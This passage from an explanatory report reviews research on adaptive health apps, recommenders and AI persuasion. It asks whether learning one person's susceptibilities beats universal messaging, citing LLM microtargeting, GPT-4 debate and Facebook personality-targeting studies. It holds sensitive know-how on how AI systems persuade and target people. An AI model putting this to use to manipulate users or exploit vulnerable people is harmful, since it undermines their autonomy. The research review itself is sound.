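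3. They ran the algorithm again from the beginning in this artificial world, with new random decisions about when to send suggestions. They did this 500 times for each participant.
4. They compared the real scores with those from the reruns. If the reruns often gave equally extreme scores, the apparent learning could be luck.

The analysis left out 28 participants who had been available for too few decisions, for example because they were often driving. It classed 18 of the remaining 63 as "interesting". About a fifth of the simulated trials had a more extreme count, so the 18 could easily be due to chance.

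The direction of the forecasts was more informative. The app's forecasts were consistently positive for 17 of the 18 participants and consistently negative for one. In each of the 500 simulated trials, fewer than 17 participants had consistently positive forecasts and more than one had consistently negative forecasts.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared each interesting participant with that person's own reruns. For 13 of the 18, the reruns almost never gave such an extreme score, and for the person whose forecast stayed above zero, none of the 500 reruns did. The other five scores could be due to chance. Even if "almost never" means less than 5% of the time, chance would produce only about three such rare scores among 63 participants, so the app had probably learned something real from several participants' own responses.

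Passing the test doesn't show that the algorithm had learned how people differed. In the simulated world, suggestions help no one, so if they really help nearly everyone, a separate algorithm for each person can discover this independently and pass every time. The 17 to 1 split would fit that explanation. In that case, a single algorithm with everyone's data could have reached the same conclusion much sooner.

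### Learning when a suggestion helps

The researchers used the same method to test whether the app had learned when to send suggestions. This time, they removed only the influence of one feature of the situation from the simulated world and kept the other effects of suggestions.

| Feature of the situation | Participants with a consistent difference in forecasts | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
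| Whether recent activity at that time of day had been unusually irregular | 39 of 60 | Unlikely: more than in any simulated trial |
| Whether the person was at home or work, or somewhere else | 7 of 12 | Unlikely: more than in any simulated trial |
| Whether the person had recently used the app a lot | 4 of 43 | Yes: fewer than in the simulated trials |

The result for recent activity is the best evidence that HeartSteps learned from individuals' data within three months. For most of these participants, the forecasts favoured suggestions at times of day when their activity had been regular. But because most of them differed in the same direction, this again looks more like a shared pattern than personal susceptibilities. The design team had also expected app use to matter, but there was no evidence in the data that it did.

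The test depends on its model of step counts, which assumes that suggestions have the same effect throughout the 90 days, but people may tire of them, as they did in the IntelligentPooling simulations. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. It also examines only what the algorithm learned, so it can't show whether participants walked more than they would have with a fixed schedule of suggestions.

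### Trials since 2023

Later health apps have moved towards pooling. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, an app that decided twice a day whether to send each person a prompt about brushing their teeth. An electric toothbrush with sensors recorded the results. Each of the 79 participants was in the trial for 70 days, so the app made 140 decisions per person.

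The researchers thought each person would provide too little data for a separate algorithm. Although they expected participants to respond differently, they gave the app a single model, updated weekly with everyone's data. The 72 participants whose data they could use accounted for about 10,000 decisions. The app could treat people differently only according to their current circumstances, such as how well they had brushed over the past week. A resampling test suggested that the app had learned in certain situations, but that its apparent learning in another was probably due to chance.

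A planned HeartSteps trial would combine the two approaches. According to *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), each participant will have a separate algorithm, but it will start with estimates from an earlier group of heart patients. The earlier trial randomized whether those patients received an activity suggestion, twice a day for about three months, which avoids confounding.

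Large deployments have so far tested the simpler question of whether personalized messages change behaviour. *NudgeRank* (2024) reports on a system that sent 1.12 million personalized health messages in 12 weeks. Among people in a physical activity programme, those who received the messages took 6.17% more steps a day than those who didn't. For people who were also in a nutrition programme, the difference was 1.89%. Both comparisons were with people who received no messages, so they don't show what personalization added. Participants who opened more messages also walked more, but active people may be more interested in messages about activity.

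*A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions* (Li and Brunskill, 2026) offers a more direct way to test whether personalization is worthwhile. It estimates how much better people would do under a personalized policy than if everyone received the single best treatment. It uses some of the data to choose both policies and other data to compare them, then repeats this with many different splits.

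Personalization can help only if different people have different best options. If a countdown clock raises Dana's purchases by ten points and her brother's by one, they differ greatly in susceptibility, but a seller would still do best to show the clock to both. Li and Brunskill reanalysed a depression trial in which doctors had randomly assigned patients to a drug, psychotherapy or both. They had 50 facts about each patient but found no statistically significant benefit from personalizing the choice. They also point out that a personalized policy can do worse than a uniform one, because finding the best treatment for each subgroup takes much more data than finding the best one overall.

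The method personalizes by characteristics recorded in advance, such as age or symptoms, so a negative result doesn't rule out a benefit from learning from each person's repeated responses. A similar comparison for an adaptive app would need one group with individual learning and another with the best pooled policy.

### How a busy feed differs

The email trial and HeartSteps do not settle whether an adaptive system can learn one person's susceptibilities well enough to improve on what it could learn from everyone. A likely reason is that both had too few responses, and a busy feed would have far more.

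| System | Decisions per person | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Email reminders | about 9 | 1 to 6 months |
| Oralytics | 140 | 70 days |
| HeartSteps | up to 450 | 90 days |
| Feed with heavy use | about 45,000 | 90 days |

In the example with four message types and a spread of 10 points, a system needs about 330 responses from one person to get 90% of the possible gain. The activity service sent each customer at most one reminder every three days, so collecting that many responses would have taken nearly three years. A feed that showed one of the four messages with every clip would collect them in less than a day of heavy use.

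But most clips in a feed don't carry such a message. If one in a hundred does, a heavy user sees five a day, which matches the number of daily decisions HeartSteps made, and collecting 330 responses takes more than two months. The feed also loses much of its advantage if the desired response is rarer than viewing, such as uploading a day's activity, which a customer can't do 500 times a day.

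## How much more does individually fitted influence achieve than universal influence?

A busy feed that attached one of four persuasive messages to one clip in a hundred would need more than two months to learn which message suits Dana. Learning this is worthwhile only if the message fitted to her beats the best single message for everyone by more than the app loses while learning.

### When fitting pays for itself

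Suppose Dana opens about half of her app's notifications. Across all users, mentioning a deadline raises the opening rate by an average of 5 percentage points, and mentioning friends raises it by 4. If the app knew nothing else about her, it should mention a deadline every time. To find out whether mentioning friends works better on her, it has to try that in some notifications. If it does so in half of them, the expected opening rate during the test is half a percentage point lower than if it always mentioned a deadline.

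How much the app gains afterwards depends on how much people differ. If each effect has a between-person spread of 10 points, 50 notifications are enough for Dana's own responses to count for as much as the population averages. An app that then sends only the message that looks better for her gains an average of 3.5 points per notification. It makes up its losses after another seven notifications, which at five a day takes under two weeks in total.

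With a spread of 2 points, reaching the same stage takes 1,250 notifications. The gain is only 0.4 points per notification, and the app breaks even after about a year and a half. A bandit would lose less by dropping the weaker message earlier, but small differences between people would still take far longer than large ones to produce a net gain.

### Three parts of an effect

The effect of a deadline on Dana has a shared part, a group part and a personal part. The shared part is the average effect on everyone, here 5 points. The group part is what her known traits predict beyond that. If Dana is 27 and deadlines work 1 point better than average on people under 30, the group part is 1 point. The personal part is whatever remains, so if the total effect on her is 8 points, the personal part is 2 points.

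An app can learn the shared part from other people before Dana arrives. Political campaigns do this on a large scale. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which campaigns tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 respondents. To use the group part, the app also needs a few facts about Dana, and it can learn the personal part only from her own responses.

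These differences help the app only if they change which message is best for a person. Some experiments make fitting look more valuable than it is because they compare matched messages with mismatched ones. Suppose two messages work equally well on average, but one works 1 point better than average on half the population and 1 point worse on the other half, while the other does the reverse. Matched messages then beat mismatched ones by 2 points, but they beat a single message sent to everyone by only 1. If one message works better on average, matching gains even less over sending that message to everyone.

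### Political messages

Microtargeting means choosing messages to fit the traits of individuals or small groups. *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much it could add to a political campaign. According to MIT Sloan, targeting by one trait had some advantage, but combining several, such as ideology, age and moral values, added nothing further. The benefit differed substantially between the two main policies the researchers tested, and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that they "didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works".

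Messages written by language models have given similar results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 tailor messages to people's political and demographic traits. On average, these did no better than the best untargeted message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but no evidence that customized messages beat a single generic one.

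The largest test involved 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), language models tried to change people's opinions in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information:

- They added the person's initial opinion, and the person's explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
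- They trained models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- They gave all of this information to a second model, which picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies.

Across all three methods, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. Other changes did more:

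| Change | Added shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after the initial stage | 3.5 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply, with open-source models | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Personal information | 0.4 |

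The average shift was about 9 points, so personal information accounted for roughly a twentieth of it. The researchers also compared several persuasion strategies, two of which adapt the argument to the listener. Moral reframing links an issue to the person's values, and deep canvassing first draws out the person's views. Both worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

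But even a model without a profile could respond to what the person said. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Part of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, although a conversation also has room for many more facts. The 0.43 points are therefore what a profile adds when the model can already adapt during the conversation.

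### Debates and matched advertising

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reported a much larger benefit. The study recorded six traits of 900 participants: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Each participant then argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, in a debate of about ten minutes. The opponent was another person or GPT-4, and some opponents of each kind were given the participant's traits.

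When GPT-4 was given the traits, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when a human opponent argued without them. When GPT-4 wasn't given the traits, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents did no better with the traits than without them.

The value of fitting is the difference between how GPT-4 performs with the traits and without them. The original article called that difference statistically significant because of a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) fixed in an *Author Correction*. The odds were 49% higher with the traits, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% lower to 128% higher. With only 150 debates of each kind, the experiment can't rule out either a large benefit or no benefit.

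The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. In the larger British experiments, models persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts. A persuader with room for only a few sentences may benefit more from knowing which argument to choose, which could explain some of the difference between the two studies.

For *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues showed Facebook ads for a beauty retailer to 3.1 million women and inferred each woman's extraversion from a single Like. Liking "Stargate", for example, suggested an introvert, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested an extravert. Women who saw an ad matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as women who saw a mismatched ad.

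This compares matched ads with mismatched ones, so it exaggerates the benefit of fitting. The published counts also allow a comparison with showing everyone the same kind of ad. If the two audiences count equally, the results are:

| Who sees which ad | Purchases per 100,000 women reached |
|---|---|
| Each audience sees the ad designed for it | 15.1 |
| Everyone sees the ad for introverts | 13.6 |
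| Everyone sees the ad for extraverts | 11.3 |
| Each audience sees the ad designed for the other | 9.8 |

Matching the ad to each woman's personality beat showing everyone the introvert ad, the better single ad, by 11%. Introverted women would have seen the introvert ad either way, so the gain comes entirely from the extraverted women. In groups of similar size, 117 extraverted women bought after seeing the extravert ad and 90 after seeing the introvert ad. Chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in ten.

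In a second experiment, the researchers advertised a crossword app to people who were high or low in openness to new experiences. People who saw matched ads were 1.31 times as likely to install the app as people who saw mismatched ones. But showing everyone the ad for people low in openness would have led about 0.75% of those reached to install the app, compared with about 0.72% for matching.

In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook does not assign ads to users at random. It shows each ad to the people it expects to respond, and one person may see both the extravert ad and the introvert ad. If the extraverts Facebook chose for the extravert ad happened to be keener shoppers than those it chose for the introvert ad, the matched ad would sell more even if its wording made no difference.

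In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that such algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies, but thought they were unlikely to explain this pattern across several experiments. Advertisers still face the problem, as the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) shows with a field test in which the platform's own tool for comparing ads showed each ad to a different mix of users.

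Matz and colleagues called their estimate conservative because they used only one Like per person. Researchers have since matched messages to fuller personality scores and found modest effects. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon and colleagues, 2024), a simulation based on four studies suggested that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people out of 100,000. The researchers call the effects "rather small" but note that a few thousand votes can decide an election. The studies measured how persuasive people found the ads, not how people voted.

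### Expert-level persuasion without a profile

AI systems have beaten expert human persuaders with a method that was the same for everyone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with elite debaters and professional canvassers in written conversations about British policy. They told every AI system to persuade by providing information, and describe no step in which it received a profile of the person it was talking to. The AI shifted opinions by about 13 percentage points, 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers.

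In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. The AI raised nearly 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had worked for that charity. It again used one strategy for everyone, which was to explain what a donation achieves.

The AI's advantage over the best debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The researchers give three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a long list may make the case look strong, or more claims may raise the chance of including the argument a particular person is most receptive to.

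If the third reason is right, a persuader can make up for not knowing a person by trying many arguments. Suppose one argument in ten would change Dana's mind. Twelve arguments picked at random would include at least one that works 72% of the time, and 37 would do so 98% of the time. A system that had spent weeks learning which arguments work on Dana might need only one, but it would change her mind only slightly more often than the 37 random arguments would.

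### Removing personal data from a shop

Personal data matters much more for choosing what to show people. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 555,800 customers of Alibaba, China's largest online retailer. For half of them, home-page recommendations continued to use personal data, including demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. The researchers removed all personal data from the recommendation system's inputs for the other half.

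Purchases fell by 81% when the recommendation algorithm ran without personal data, according to a summary in Harvard Business Review (2024). Without that data, the algorithm showed more mainstream products and larger sellers. Clicks and browsing also fell sharply, and niche merchants and customers lost the most, according to an earlier version of the article (2020).

The 81% probably overstates the gain over the best possible universal page. The researchers took data away from an algorithm designed to use it, and a shop that had to show everyone the same products would presumably choose them more carefully. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes search as the active counterpart to recommendation, so some customers may have searched the site for products the home page no longer showed them and bought them there. Even so, the effect is far larger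 than any in the persuasion experiments.

### Why interests may vary more than responses to persuasion

Most products are useless to most people. A tent is worth a lot to campers and almost nothing to other people, and no amount of testing will find one product that suits everyone.

Suppose a shop's customers are split equally among twenty hobbies. A customer buys 10% of the products recommended for their own hobby and 0.5% of those for other hobbies. The shop sells about one of every hundred products it shows if it shows everyone products for the same hobby, and ten if it knows each customer's hobby and shows products for that.

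A good argument or a deadline may work at least a little on nearly everyone. Suppose four messages each shift opinion by an average of 10 points, with a spread of 2 points between people. Choosing the best message for each person then adds only about 2 points to that 10-point average, because people differ little in how they respond.

There is some evidence that responses to persuasion are fairly uniform, at least across groups. According to Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* (2021), earlier research on political advertisements consistently found small and uniform effects. Aggarwal et al. (2023) concluded that the effect of even a large digital campaign on turnout probably varies only modestly between voters. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had a statistically significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined.

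But people in the same group can still differ. In Kaptein and Eckles's book-rating experiment, some students reacted against a message that worked on most others, and personality questionnaires explained little of the variation. Susceptibilities also take more data to detect than interests, so some of the apparent uniformity may come from experiments that were too small to detect differences.

### What a few traits and one conversation leave out

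The persuasion experiments mostly measure the group part of an effect. The system received between one and about a dozen facts about each person, and usually had one message or conversation to use them in. None of the experiments had the system try different approaches on the same person for weeks and keep what worked. The small gains from traits therefore don't show how much a system could gain by learning the personal part.

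Under the simple model used for pooled data, the share of the possible gain that a system achieves is the square root of the share of variance it can predict in how people respond to different messages. If traits predict 4% of that variance, choosing messages by traits achieves 20% of the gain that perfect knowledge would. The 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025 would then imply a gain of about 2.2 points from perfect knowledge. That gain would be about 0.9 points if traits predict 25% of the variance, and 4.3 points if they predict 1%. Nobody knows the true share, and the calculation assumes that the models in that study used the traits well. If they used them badly, the gain from perfect knowledge could be larger.

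A recommender in ordinary use would have trouble achieving that gain with political opinions. The researchers asked people for their views before and after each conversation, but a recommender seldom gets data on whether a clip has changed someone's mind. It also can't repeat the test on an issue once the person's opinion has moved, so it would have to learn from one issue which arguments will work on another. Sales and viewing time are easier to learn from because the system records them anyway.

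Repetition might also matter more than fit. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the follow-up five to ten months later. The experiments didn't test whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. A feed that someone opens every day can repeat an influence before it fades, whether or not the influence is fitted to that person.

A small average gain can also come from a large effect on a few people. If fitting added 20 points for 2% of users and nothing for everyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, about the same as in the 2025 experiments. Fitting might add that much for those 2% if they resembled the simulated vulnerable users.
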